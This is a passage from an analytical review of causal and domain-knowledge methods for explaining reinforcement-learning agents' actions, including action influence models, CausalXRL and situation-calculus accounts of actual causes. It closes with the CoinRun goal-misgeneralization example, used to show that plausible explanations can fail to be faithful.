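The contrastive explanation also draws on only part of Miller's account of such explanations. Madumal and colleagues say that keeping only the differences corresponds to Miller's difference condition, but Miller also requires that whatever we cite be at least part of an actual cause of what happened. *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates this requirement as its first condition. The number of depots may well have been a cause of the agent's choice, but the method doesn't check whether it was.

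*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020), a follow-up by the same group, contains an example that goes wrong for this reason. A robot has to bring someone coffee, and she gets it only if the robot has the coffee and is in the right place. They name the pair of conditions as the actual cause because both have to be true. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, that is why the pair isn't a cause. Changing either condition would have left her without coffee, so each is a cause by itself and the pair isn't minimal.

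In an action influence model of the drone, an expert could draw arrows from the storm to damage and from the length of the flight to the remaining charge, with the two routes as actions. The operator would then get the explanation that the drone took the longer route to avoid damage and recharge on the way, because the goal is to deliver parcels intact. This is sensible, but she would get the same explanation for a drone whose network ignored the weather and responded only to its battery. The model's equations describe the drone's environment, which is the same whichever rule the network follows.

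Madumal and colleagues acknowledge this in their follow-up, writing that action influence models explain "why an action would be a good idea" but not why the agent chose it.

### Predicting what the agent will do next

Madumal and colleagues tested the model by using it to predict the agent's actions. For each equation, they calculated how far the variable would move from its current value $x_t$ and predicted the action with the largest effect:

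$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a}\ \max_{X}\ \lvert F_{X,a}(s_t) - x_t \rvert.$$

The idea is that a well-trained agent will do whatever makes the most difference. It was tested in six environments, each with an agent trained by a different algorithm. With the best regression method for each, accuracy ranged from about 57% in BipedalWalker, where a simulated robot learns to walk, to 95% in StarCraft. BipedalWalker has continuous actions, which the model can't handle well. The accuracies are hard to interpret without knowing how well a simple guess would do. In CartPole, for example, the model was right 86% of the time, but the agent has only two actions.

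They also ran a study in which 120 people watched clips of the StarCraft agent and asked "why" and "why not" questions about it. A quarter of them got causal explanations with a picture of the relevant part of the graph, and another quarter got a more detailed version of these. The rest got either no explanation or a simpler one from an earlier method, which named a variable that the action was likely to increase. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action in each, scoring 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer.

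| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Causal, more detailed | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

The causal explanations did significantly better than both baselines, but the more detailed version did not. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8, so the people without explanations had learned very little. The averages hardly changed when Madumal and colleagues gave no points for "I don't know". These averages correspond to about five and a half correct predictions out of eight with causal explanations and just over four without explanations.

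People also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but the difference in their ratings for understanding was not significant. The effect on trust was not significant either. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust an agent, or that their agent was "simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player".

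These results show that the explanations helped people predict the agent. This could be because people learned something about its policy, or because they learned how the game works and assumed that a trained agent would play sensibly. Most participants rated themselves as fairly inexperienced at StarCraft, and the causal explanations came with a diagram of how the game works. The study wasn't designed to test whether such explanations are true of the agent.

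### Adding a copy of the policy

The follow-up first examined how people themselves explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty people watched StarCraft agents and wrote 240 explanations. They most often mentioned the agent's actions and features of the game, followed by what the agent would do later. A typical explanation was that the agent wants barracks so that it can train soldiers and attack. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which one event makes another possible and the second causes the outcome. For instance, rain from a storm freezes overnight, and the next day someone slips on the ice.

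Distal explanations add such future actions, and they also try to fix the problem that the graph doesn't describe the policy. The method has three parts:

- A small decision tree, trained to imitate the agent, supplies the conditions under which it chooses each action. The tree has only as many end points as there are actions.
- The action influence graph supplies the chain from the action to the rewards. The explanation keeps only those of the tree's conditions that also lie on this chain.
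- A recurrent neural network, which is a type of network that processes sequences, predicts the later action that the current one makes possible.

When a user asks why the agent is training marines instead of building barracks, the method generates the explanation that the army is smaller than the optimal 18 units and that training marines will enable an attack.

Some of the answers now come from a tree that models the agent. For "why not" questions, the method takes the conditions that led the tree to its choice, moves each value just past its threshold and runs the tree again. In one example, lowering the number of barracks from 3 to 1.99 makes the tree choose to build barracks instead of a depot, so the number of barracks goes into the explanation. This is a but-for test on the tree, and it would fail for the drone just as the test on the network did.

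Filtering the conditions through the graph can also remove something important. When someone asks why the agent built a depot, the conditions in the tree are the size of the army and the number of barracks. Barracks aren't on the chain from depots to rewards, so the explanation includes only the size of the army. But in this tree, the number of barracks determines whether the agent builds a depot or more barracks. The explanation can omit it because the graph shows what a depot affects, which may not include everything that led the agent to build one.

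The tree predicted the agents' actions better than the action influence model did in all six environments.

| Environment | Number of actions | Action influence model (best of three) | Small decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| MountainCar | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| LunarLander | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
| BipedalWalker | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |

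A second study, with 90 people, used three StarCraft scenarios, in which the agent fought an enemy, rescued a missing unit, or needed a person's help with a construction project. With distal explanations, people answered 60%, 80% and 81% of the questions correctly in the three scenarios, compared with 38%, 62% and 46% without explanations. The original causal explanations were significantly better than no explanation only in the fighting scenario, where people who received them got about half the answers right. Distal explanations were significantly better than the original ones only in the construction scenario. Participants there were asked what they should do next, so an explanation that includes the next step in the plan has an obvious advantage.

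Distal explanations require as much expert input as action influence models do. Madumal and colleagues drew the graphs for all their environments by hand and expect this to become infeasible in larger domains.

### Learning the arrows

Saulières also identifies the hand-drawn graph as the main shortcoming of action influence models, and lists several attempts to learn the graph instead. Yu, Ruan and Xing (2023), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model*, go furthest in using a learned graph for explanation. Their method learns a graph from the agent's experience and turns it into an action influence model, and it also works with continuous actions.

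The learned graph has the current state and action on one side and the next state on the other. Let $u_i$ be one of the current variables and $v_j$ one of the next ones. The method draws an arrow between them if $u_i$ still helps to predict $v_j$ once we know all the other current variables, $u_{-i}$:

$$u_i \rightarrow v_j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i},$$

where $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". This rule finds the right arrows if the next variables don't affect one another within a single step.

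A graph like this covers all actions at once, but an explanation of one action needs only the arrows that matter for that action. Yu and colleagues therefore predict each $v_j$ with a neural network that gives every variable a weight,

$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i^{\top} q^j)}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(k_{i'}^{\top} q^j)},$$

where the vector $k_i$ belongs to the variable and the vector $q^j$ depends only on the action. Arrows with a low weight under the current action drop out. To explain an action, the method takes or simulates the next few steps under the agent's policy, links the graphs for these steps together, and highlights every path to a reward.

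In a StarCraft task where the agent has to produce marines, the learned chain explained well why the agent built supply depots. The agent needs one before it can build barracks, and more to support a larger army. An expert would have drawn much the same arrows. But the graph had no arrow from workers to money, although players know that more workers bring in more money. The agent hadn't built enough workers during training for the connection to show up in the data.

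In a spacecraft-landing task, the method found nothing that affected whether the craft came to rest, because the data from the policy contained too little evidence about it. Yu and colleagues concluded that coming to rest wasn't an important consideration for the policy. That doesn't follow, because an agent that cared a great deal about an outcome might produce it so reliably that the data would contain hardly any variation to learn from.

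To measure accuracy, they built an artificial environment with misleading correlations and a known graph. Their method recovered 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action gave 97.0%, and using the weights without first testing for independence gave 90.0%. In the StarCraft task, using the weights alone produced explanations such as the claim that supply depots naturally increase with time.

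Their learned model is also accurate enough to train an agent with, and in four tasks the resulting agents did about as well as those trained with denser, unreadable models. If an agent learned from simulations in this model, an error in the model, such as the missing arrow from workers to money, could also have affected the agent's training. An explanation from the model is then more closely connected to the agent than one from a graph drawn by an outsider, though the finished policy may not respond to the same variables as the model.

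Other researchers have also learned models of the agent's environment. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) learns how each state leads to the next and measures how sensitive the next state is to each current variable. These scores varied 82% less between similar states than random scores did, but random scores are a weak baseline. *Explaining Agent Interactions through their Causal Behavior and Counterfactuals* (Islam, Barua and colleagues, October 2026) applies a learned causal model to an agent that controls a simulated wireless network, again explaining its actions by causal chains and counterfactuals.

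### Arrows from average effects

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) raise two objections to this line of work in *CausalXRL*. Independence tests are slow when there are many variables, and putting actions on the arrows makes little sense in games where an agent orders many units at once. For instance, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base would be there whenever they attacked it, so a viewer would learn nothing she couldn't see by watching.

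The arrows in these graphs connect features of the situation. The main test case is MicroRTS, a small strategy game in which a blue team and a red team gather resources, build barracks and train several kinds of soldier. The raw state has 27 numbers for each of 256 squares. MicroRTS experts reduced this to a short list of counts, such as the number of blue barracks or of red heavy soldiers. Zhang and colleagues also describe a procedure for agreeing on such a list, in which experts propose features independently, debate them while reviewing replays and then vote. Choosing the variables is the only task that all four methods leave to people.

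| Method | Variables | Arrows | What the method learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action influence model | Expert | Expert | An equation for each variable and action |
| Distal explanations | Expert | Expert | A copy of the policy and a predictor of later actions |
| Causal world model | Person who sets up the task | Learned | The arrows, and how each variable changes |
| CausalXRL | Expert | Learned | The effect of each feature on every other |

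Yu and colleagues chose 6 of the hundreds of variables that StarCraft provides for their task. They also needed a reward function written in terms of known variables.

To find the arrows, CausalXRL proceeds as follows:

1. It replays many episodes and records the features whenever any of them changes.
2. For every pair of features, it trains a model to predict how much feature $i$ will change next, based on feature $j$ and all the others. The model adds up the predictions of many small decision trees and estimates its own uncertainty.
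3. It uses the model $f$ to estimate the effect of $j$ on $i$ while the other features stay as they were:

$$\tau_{ji}^{(t)} = f\bigl(\kappa_j = 1,\ \kappa_{\text{rest}}^{(t)}\bigr) - f\bigl(\kappa_j = 0,\ \kappa_{\text{rest}}^{(t)}\bigr).$$

4. It draws an arrow from $j$ to $i$ if at least 97.5% of the estimates are on the same side of zero.

Here $\kappa_j$ is the value of feature $j$. If the feature is a count, 0 means the average and 1 means one standard deviation above it. The other features include the time since the start of the game, because many things increase together as a game goes on. With $n$ features there are about $n^2$ pairs to check. In a version of MicroRTS with 14 features, building the graph took half a second, compared with 7 and 21 seconds for two standard methods based on independence tests.

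The result is a global graph of the agent's play. To explain a single situation, the method repeats the third and fourth steps using only that situation's features, and labels each arrow with the size of the effect. In one example, a local graph has an arrow from blue barracks to blue ranged soldiers and another, with a negative effect, from blue ranged soldiers to red heavy soldiers. This suggests that the agent builds barracks to train ranged soldiers who can kill the red ones, and a few steps later in the game a new ranged soldier did kill one.

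Kekić and colleagues changed an agent's actions at random to see what happened, whereas CausalXRL only analyses recorded games. Its estimates are therefore correct only if the experts' list includes everything that affects both features in a pair, which Zhang and colleagues assume it does.

### What an average effect leaves out

The arrows in the global graph are type-level claims. Suppose again that storms affect 20% of the drone's flights and low batteries 10%, independently. A storm changes the drone's route whenever the battery is full, which is on 90% of flights, so its average effect on the choice of the longer route is 0.9. By the same reasoning, the average effect of a low battery is 0.8. Both averages would still be correct on a day when there was no storm and the battery was full.

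The local graph reflects today's conditions, but this makes its explanation of the drone's route worse. When the features fully determine the outcome, a local effect is a but-for test on one feature at a time, so the storm and the low battery each score zero again. Even if the method had learned the drone's behaviour perfectly, today's graph would have no arrow from either condition to the route.

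When the features don't fully determine the outcome, a local effect is an average over all the situations with the same feature values. Two games can have the same number of soldiers of each kind but in different positions. In the MicroRTS example, the graph has arrows from both blue ranged and blue heavy soldiers to red heavy soldiers. If a blue ranged soldier kills a red heavy soldier while a blue heavy soldier stands next to the target, ready to strike, we can't tell from the graph which of them killed it. We would have to look at what happened in that game and apply a test for actual causes. Methods such as MeanRESP use such a test, but CausalXRL does not.

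### Fidelity and eight experts

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the local graphs could predict an agent's actions. They treated the action as one more feature and predicted it from the features with arrows pointing to it, giving more weight to stronger arrows.

| Environment | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% |
| LunarLander | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
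| PongDuel | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% |

CausalXRL did best in the three more complex environments. However, the test included only situations where the graph had an arrow to the action, so it would have left out a case like today's flight. The predictions also used features that the global graph doesn't show as causes of the action. The method uses many trees where the baseline uses one, which might explain some of its advantage. The accuracies are therefore better evidence that the underlying model can predict the agent than that the arrows show the right reasons. Zhang and colleagues describe the graphs as "causal surrogates" for the policy's behaviour and don't claim to recover its internal computations. They did not compare CausalXRL with action influence models, because those explain how actions change the state.

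Zhang and colleagues then ran what they present as an exploratory study with eight people who had at least seven years' experience of strategy games. Each person answered some questions with the local graphs and others with Shapley-based scores for each feature and the ability to look back at earlier moments in the game. The participants got 8 out of 8 right with the graphs and 4 out of 8 without them. One question was which kind of blue unit would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy soldiers, which is close to asking people to read the graph.

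The experts gave the local graphs average ratings between 4 and 5 out of 5 on every measure of explanation quality and trust. The study had no comparison group, so these ratings don't show that the graphs did better than action influence models, which had no significant effect on trust in a study where some people rated the agent without causal explanations.

One expert was confused by a loop in which blue heavy soldiers and blue ranged soldiers each reduced the number of the other. The experimenter had to explain that the loop represented a trade-off between training one kind and the other. Both arrows also appear in the global graph, but they disappear when the threshold for drawing an arrow rises from 95% to 99%.

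## Causal explanations from a theory of actions, beliefs and goals

Unlike the graph-based methods, methods that describe agents in logic test whether something was an actual cause. A person writes down what the agents know and want, so an explanation can trace an action back to a goal and then to what gave the agent that goal. Most of this work uses the situation calculus, a logical language for actions and change that dates back to John McCarthy's work in the 1960s.

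### Describing a world by its actions

A situation in this language is a history of actions. $S_0$ is the starting point, and $do(a,s)$ is the situation that results from performing action $a$ in situation $s$. Facts that can change, such as a drone's location, take the situation as their last argument. These facts change only through actions, which include events that no agent performs, such as a pipe bursting.

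Khan (2022), in *Behaviour Explanation via Causal Analysis of Mental States*, describes rescue drones that fly from a start to a destination by way of one of two waypoints, which we can call A and B. A precondition axiom gives the conditions under which an action is possible. For drone $d$ flying from $x$ to $y$, it amounts to

$$Poss(fly(d,x,y),s) \equiv Flying(d,s) \land At(d,x,s) \land Route(x,y) \land \lnot Know(d, Storm(y), s).$$

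The drone must be in the air and at $x$, there must be a route, and the drone must not know of a thunderstorm at $y$. A successor-state axiom gives the exact conditions under which a fact is true after an action:

$$At(d,x,do(a,s)) \equiv \exists w.\, a = fly(d,w,x) \;\lor\; \bigl(At(d,x,s) \land \lnot\exists y.\, a = fly(d,x,y)\bigr).$$

The drone is at $x$ after an action if the action took it there, or if it was already there and the action didn't take it away. One axiom of this kind covers every action, so we don't need a separate axiom for the fact that sending a radio message leaves a drone where it is.

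### The action that made it true for good

In 2018 Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski used the situation calculus to define the causes of an effect that was false at the start of a history and true at the end. They called these achievement causes. Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, express the definition in two steps. The primary cause of $\varphi$ in history $s$ is the action that made $\varphi$ true for good. Action $a$ at time $t$ is the primary cause if

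$$\exists s_a.\; time(s_a)=t \,\land\, S_0 < do(a,s_a) \le s \,\land\, \lnot\varphi[s_a] \,\land\, \forall s'.\bigl(do(a,s_a)\le s'\le s \supset \varphi[s']\bigr),$$

where $\supset$ means "implies". So $\varphi$ was false just before $a$, and true from then until the end of the history.

The other step finds the earlier actions that made this one possible and effective. If $a'$ is the primary cause, we cut off the history just before $a'$, replace $\varphi$ with the effect "$a'$ is possible, and $\varphi$ would be true after it", and look for the primary cause of that effect. We repeat this until no earlier action qualifies.

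In Khan and Lespérance's example, a robot holding a block drops it, cools it rapidly (which makes it fragile), cools another block, picks up the first one and drops it again. This time it breaks. The last drop is the primary cause. For that drop to break the block, the robot had to be holding a fragile block, which became true when it picked the block up. For the robot to pick up a fragile block, the block had to be fragile and the robot's gripper had to be empty, and both were true once the robot had cooled the block. The gripper was empty because of the first drop. So every action is a cause except cooling the other block.

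The definition handles preemption without the contingencies that Halpern and Pearl need. Khan and Soutchanski, in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Actual Root Causes*, describe a car that a hacker takes over remotely. The owner recovers it, installs a security patch and drives to an intersection where a second hacker is waiting. The second hacker copies the signal from the car's key, takes control and erases the patch, and then the first hacker attacks again. Under the definition, the car ends up under a hacker's control because the owner drove to the intersection and the second hacker attacked there. The first hacker's attacks are not causes, since the owner recovered the car after one and it was already under a hacker's control before the other.

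Khan and Soutchanski point out that Batusov and Soutchanski's definition leaves out what would have happened otherwise, although experiments suggest that people think about causes in this way. They propose a related definition that is more counterfactual.

This matters because the original definition can count an action as a cause when it made no difference. Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026), in *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, apply it to a power plant whose cooling system fails, gets repaired and fails again. The repair counts as a cause of the system being out of order at the end, because a system that has already failed can't fail again until it is repaired. But without the repair, the system would have been out of order anyway. Lewis's chains of dependence had a similar weakness.

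The definition also gives an odd answer for the delivery drone. Suppose a storm warning arrives at noon, the battery runs low ten minutes later, and the drone then takes the longer route. We can write its rule as a precondition that the longer route is possible only if there is a storm or the battery is low. This precondition became true at noon and stayed true, so the storm warning is a cause and the low battery isn't. If the battery had run low first, the low battery would be a cause and the storm warning wouldn't. But the drone's network receives both conditions at once when it chooses, so their order shouldn't matter as it does when one rock reaches a bottle before another. And if there had been a storm from the start of the record, neither condition would be a cause, because only actions in the record can be causes.

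### Causes that change what an agent knows

Khan and Lespérance extend the definition to knowledge. An agent knows something if it is true in every situation the agent considers possible. Suppose the robot doesn't know whether its block was fragile at the start. If the block was fragile, the first drop broke it and is the only cause. The first drop is a cause in either case, so the robot knows that it was a cause, but doesn't know whether its later actions were. If the robot knows that only glass blocks were fragile at the start, it can find out by checking whether this one is glass.

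Finding something out can also be a cause. In another example, a thief goes to a bank, queues, watches a customer enter her PIN, leaves the queue, steals her card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. The causes of the thief having the money are going to the bank, seeing the PIN, stealing the card and making the withdrawal. Seeing the PIN changed only what the thief knew, but it is a cause because nobody can withdraw money without knowing the PIN.

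### Why the rescue drone went by way of B

Khan extends the definition again, to intentions. Each agent has a list of goals in order of priority. To find its intentions, we go down the list and keep every goal that is compatible with what the agent knows and with the goals already kept. The first drone's main goal is to reach the destination, and its other goal is to visit A on the way. There is a thunderstorm at A, which the controller knows about and the drone doesn't.

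| Time | Action |
|---|---|
| 0 | Drone 1 takes off |
| 1 | The controller tells drone 1 about the storm at A |
| 2 | The controller asks drone 1 to visit B |
| 3 | The controller tells drone 2 about the storm |
| 4 | The controller sends drone 2 a request |
| 5 | Drone 1 flies to B |
| 6 | Drone 1 flies to the destination |

Why did drone 1 visit B? The primary cause is its flight to B at time 5, which is true but tells us nothing new. Khan therefore defines explanation more broadly than causation. An action explains an effect if it caused the effect, or if it caused the intention behind another action that explains the effect. Leaving out the times and situations, we can write this as

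$$Explains(a,\varphi) \equiv Causes(a,\varphi) \lor \exists a',\psi.\,\bigl[Explains(a',\varphi) \land Behind(\psi,a') \land Causes(a, Int(\psi))\bigr],$$

where $Int(\psi)$ means that the agent who performed $a'$ intends $\psi$, and $Behind(\psi,a')$ means that this was its intention in performing $a'$. The definition refers to itself, so an explanation can pass through the intentions of several agents.

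A separate program has to identify the intention behind each action. Khan treats this program as a black box and assumes it attributes the flight to an intention to visit B. *Explaining Agent Behaviour via Causal Analysis of Mental States* (Rostamigiv and Khan, 2023) gives the controller's request at time 2 as the only cause of that intention. So the request explains why the drone visited B, and the message and request to drone 2 are not part of the explanation.

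However, the axioms appear to lead to a different answer. The drone can reach its destination only through A or B. Once it knows about the storm, it can't fly to A, so it has to visit B. In this theory, an agent also intends whatever has to happen for its intentions to succeed. The drone therefore intends to visit B from time 1, before the request, and the storm warning is the cause of that intention. If there were a third waypoint, the warning would leave two routes open, and the request would be the cause.

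The warning also seems the better answer to Rostamigiv and Khan's question of why the drone visited B rather than taking its usual path through A.

### Does explicit knowledge make better explanations?

Rostamigiv and Khan argue that systems built on explicit knowledge "might indeed be more suitable" for explaining behaviour than purely learned ones. Their account has clear advantages. Its explanations use terms people use about one another, such as requests and intentions, and anyone can check them against the axioms. Nobody could have found the problem with the request by inspecting a neural network's settings. But the problem shows that readable axioms don't guarantee a correct explanation, even in an example with two drones and seven actions.

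Their only evidence for the claim is this one example. They didn't compare the account with an explanation of a learned agent or test whether it helped anyone understand the drones. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, reviews a study by Michael Winikoff that did test explanations of agents with explicit beliefs and goals. In some scenarios people preferred contrastive explanations, which could increase their trust in the system and their sense that they understood it. But in some cases, full explanations left people less confident in the system than no explanation did. So even when the relevant facts are available in readable form, someone still has to choose which of them to mention.

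The account also relies heavily on the program that identifies intentions. Suppose the program had attributed the flight to an intention to reach the destination, which would be just as reasonable. The drone had that intention from the start, so no action in the history caused it, and the explanation would include neither the request nor the warning.

Rostamigiv and Khan list other limitations. Their account assumes that every action has a predictable result, that all the agents can see every action, and that the exact order of events is known. The drones also accept any request, even one that conflicts with their current intentions.

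### Uncertain outcomes and gradual changes

Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, drop the assumption that actions have predictable results. They split each action into what the agent does and how the environment reacts. If we have a record of the reactions, we can use the earlier definition unchanged. If we know only the agent's actions $\vec{\alpha}$, we have to consider every history $s$ they could have produced in which the effect occurred:

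$$\text{possibly causes:}\quad \exists s.\; Do(\vec{\alpha},S_0,s) \land \varphi[s] \land \exists e.\, Causes(\beta(e),t,\varphi,s),$$

$$\text{certainly causes:}\quad \forall s.\; Do(\vec{\alpha},S_0,s) \land \varphi[s] \supset \exists e.\, Causes(\beta(e),t,\varphi,s).$$

Here $\beta$ is the agent's action at time $t$ and $e$ is the environment's reaction to it. In their example, a robot moves through two risky places and then to a safe one, and at some point its communications become vulnerable to interference. The move to the first risky place is certainly a cause of the vulnerability, because the robot either became vulnerable there or had to pass through it to reach the second, where it became vulnerable. The move to the second is only possibly a cause, because the robot may already have been vulnerable.

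The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of uncertain actions. Khan and colleagues avoid listing them all by working backward through the actions, turning a question about the end of a history into an equivalent question about its start.

*Reasoning About Causal Knowledge in Nondeterministic Domains*, by Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv, describes a case where only one of two places is risky, and the robot knows neither which one nor how the environment reacted. If the robot checks and finds that it is vulnerable, it knows that its first move was a cause. If it then learns that the second place is the risky one, it also knows that it became vulnerable there and that both moves were causes. Investigations often work this way, with each new finding ruling out some of the possible histories.

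The power-plant paper by Khan and colleagues deals with effects that build up gradually. In its example, a reactor core starts at −50 degrees. A pipe bursts at 5 seconds, and the temperature starts rising by 35 degrees per second. The cooling system fails at 15 seconds, and the rate increases to 100 degrees per second. Someone measures the radiation at 20 seconds, and the core passes 1,000 degrees at 22 seconds. The measurement was the last action before the core passed 1,000 degrees, but it had no effect on the temperature. The paper therefore defines the cause of a gradual change as the action that started the process under way when the effect occurred, which here is the failure of the cooling system.

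The burst pipe passes the but-for test, because without it the core would have reached only 555 degrees by the time of the repair. But it is a secondary cause rather than a primary one, and Khan and colleagues leave secondary causes for later work.

They also connect their definition to counterfactuals. If we replace the primary cause with an action that does nothing, and do the same to any backup causes, either the effect disappears or the rest of the history becomes impossible. A cause can therefore pass this test only because a later action depended on it, even if the effect would have happened anyway.

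All these definitions assume that actions happen one at a time. Researchers have begun to extend them to games in which several agents act at once. That is closer to what we would need to explain cases where a storm and a low battery matter at the same moment.

### Why this plan and not that one

Ex-Plan answers contrastive questions about belief-desire-intention agents, whose programs contain explicit beliefs, goals and plans. It works with a programming language called AgentSpeak, in which each plan has a trigger, a list of conditions and a list of things to do. Davies and Esfandiari's example is a household robot that orders beer online. Its owner asks why it didn't get a beer from the fridge. Ex-Plan takes four steps:

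1. It finds the plan behind the actual action, which applies when the robot is at the fridge and there is no beer in it.
2. It looks for plans that include the alternative action. If there are several, it picks the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the actual plan.
3. It lists the conditions that the alternative plan has and the actual plan lacks, $\Delta = Pre(\pi_F) \setminus Pre(\pi_R)$. The important one here is that there is beer in the fridge.
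4. It searches the log for the last event that made each of these conditions false. Here, that is the moment when the robot dropped its belief that there was beer in the fridge.

In effect, the last step looks for the primary achievement cause of the condition being false. Ex-Plan goes no further, so the owner won't find out who took the last beer.

The method would work well for the delivery drone if a programmer had written its rule as plans. One plan would be for the short route, with the conditions that there is no storm and that the battery isn't low. Two more would be for the longer route, one for storms and one for low batteries. Whichever longer-route plan the drone followed today, that plan would include neither of the short route's conditions, and both conditions were false. Ex-Plan would therefore return the storm warning and the drop in charge, which are the two parts of the cause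 under Halpern's 2015 definition. The operator would learn that both ruled out the short route.

This answer depends on how the programmer divided the rule into plans. Ex-Plan also doesn't check whether the alternative plan was relevant when the agent chose. Davies and Esfandiari leave that check for future work. They demonstrated the method on three AgentSpeak programs.

### What a trained policy lacks

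To use any of these methods on the real delivery drone, someone would first have to turn its sensor readings into facts such as "there is a storm" and write axioms for how actions change those facts. This is a lot of work, but engineers who build simulators do something similar. A log of the drone's actions is easy to get.

The drone's reasons for choosing one possible action over another are harder to supply. Precondition axioms normally describe what an agent can do, and a drone can usually fly either route. Like the arrows in an action influence model, these axioms would be the same for a drone that ignored the weather. The example above worked only because we wrote the drone's rule into a precondition, and the drone's operator doesn't have that rule. A decision tree distilled from the network could replace the rule, but any mistake in the tree would carry into the explanation.

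Beliefs and goals are even harder to identify in a trained network, because it has only parameters and doesn't list them as an AgentSpeak program does. A program could infer goals from behaviour, as Khan's does, but it might infer the drone's goal from the same flight that the goal is supposed to explain. If the drone had learned to turn left at every storm and B happened to be on the left, the program could still conclude that the drone intended to visit B.

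## What domain knowledge adds, and whether the result is true of the agent

An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to someone who knows the situation, and faithful if it is true of the process that produced the behaviour. For example, if a drone turns left at every storm, the explanation that it intended to visit B is plausible but not faithful. Domain knowledge tends to make explanations plausible, because it consists of things people already believe about the world, but it is less clear whether domain knowledge also makes them faithful.

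### What each kind of explanation offers

Domain knowledge supplies the terms people want an explanation in. In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) imagine a vision system that fails to detect a pedestrian. An engineer may want to know whether it would have detected her in brighter clothing, but the system's inputs are pixels, and it is easy to draw wrong conclusions about clothing from changes to pixels. Domain knowledge also extends an explanation from an action to its consequences, for example from a delivery drone's route to the state of the parcel when it arrives.

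It also allows explanations of the form "in order to". *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines this phrase precisely. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if another action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. For example, Alice wouldn't bother watering her plants if they were sure to grow anyway, so she waters them in order to make them grow. When an agent has several reasons for acting, we look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would make the other action just as good.

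We can try this on the drone, using its own estimates from the reward-decomposition example, where the longer route scored −6 and the short route −15. If the short route had been guaranteed to be as safe from storm damage as the longer one, it would still have scored only −10, and if it had been guaranteed to be as safe from running out of charge, only −8. With both guarantees it would have scored −3, which beats the longer route. So the drone took the longer route to avoid both dangers. This answer uses domain terms, but the numbers come from the agent.

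Methods that read the policy need no expert, and they can expose something that nobody thought to ask about. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) trains policies that are themselves decision trees, so there is no underlying network for the tree to misrepresent. In one example, an agent had to cross a grid to reach a goal that was always in the top right corner, with lava always in the same place. The tree solved the task, but its tests showed that the agent hadn't learned to look for the goal. Training on random layouts produced a tree that could solve those too.

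### The objection to explaining an agent by its world

The main objection to domain explanations has three premises and a conclusion:

1. An explanation of an action must be true of whatever produced the action.
2. The agent's policy produced the action.
3. A model of the domain describes what actions lead to, and it is the same whatever policy the agent has.
4. So a domain explanation can fit two agents equally well and be false of one of them.

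The first premise doesn't apply to every question. Someone who asks why a parcel was late may need to hear about a blocked landing pad. But if they ask why the agent chose as it did, I don't see how to avoid the premise.

Domain knowledge can reasonably explain where a policy came from. Storms damage parcels and training rewarded intact parcels, so training favoured policies that avoid storms. But this explanation assumes that training picked out storms and not something that usually comes with them. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) compare training with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who care more about food and love. They also trained agents that learned to pursue something other than what training rewarded.

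### The agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts on the left and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which is the only source of reward. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

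The agent sometimes got the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a similar agent in *CoinRun* and found that it collected the coin in 59.1% of levels with random coin positions. A program that only moved right, with random jumps, collected it in 55.5%. The researchers attributed the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends.

Suppose we had seen only the training levels and asked why the agent ran right. An expert's causal graph would have an arrow from running right to reaching the coin, and another from the coin to the reward. The explanation would be that the agent ran right to get the coin. Both arrows are correct, but the explanation is false. Learning the graph from the agent's experience wouldn't have helped, because in training the coin was always at the end of the level.

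A saliency map would have been ambiguous. Langosco and colleagues made maps for the critic, which estimates future reward and guides the policy's training. The maps gave a lot of weight to the end wall and occasionally to the coin, enemies and buzzsaws. From these alone, the researchers could tell only that the wall seemed to matter more than the coin. A similar problem arises in Pong. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports a 99.6% correlation between the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle, so if a map highlights both, we can't tell which one the agent follows.

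Moving the coin directly tests whether the agent was running right to get it. If so, the agent should have changed course when the coin was elsewhere. It didn't, but that result doesn't show what the agent was doing instead. It might have been heading for the wall, as the critic's maps suggest, or just going right. Langosco and colleagues therefore built levels with an end wall that the agent could pass through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, but the agent passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. Even a perfectly accurate map of the critic would therefore have given the wrong explanation of the policy.

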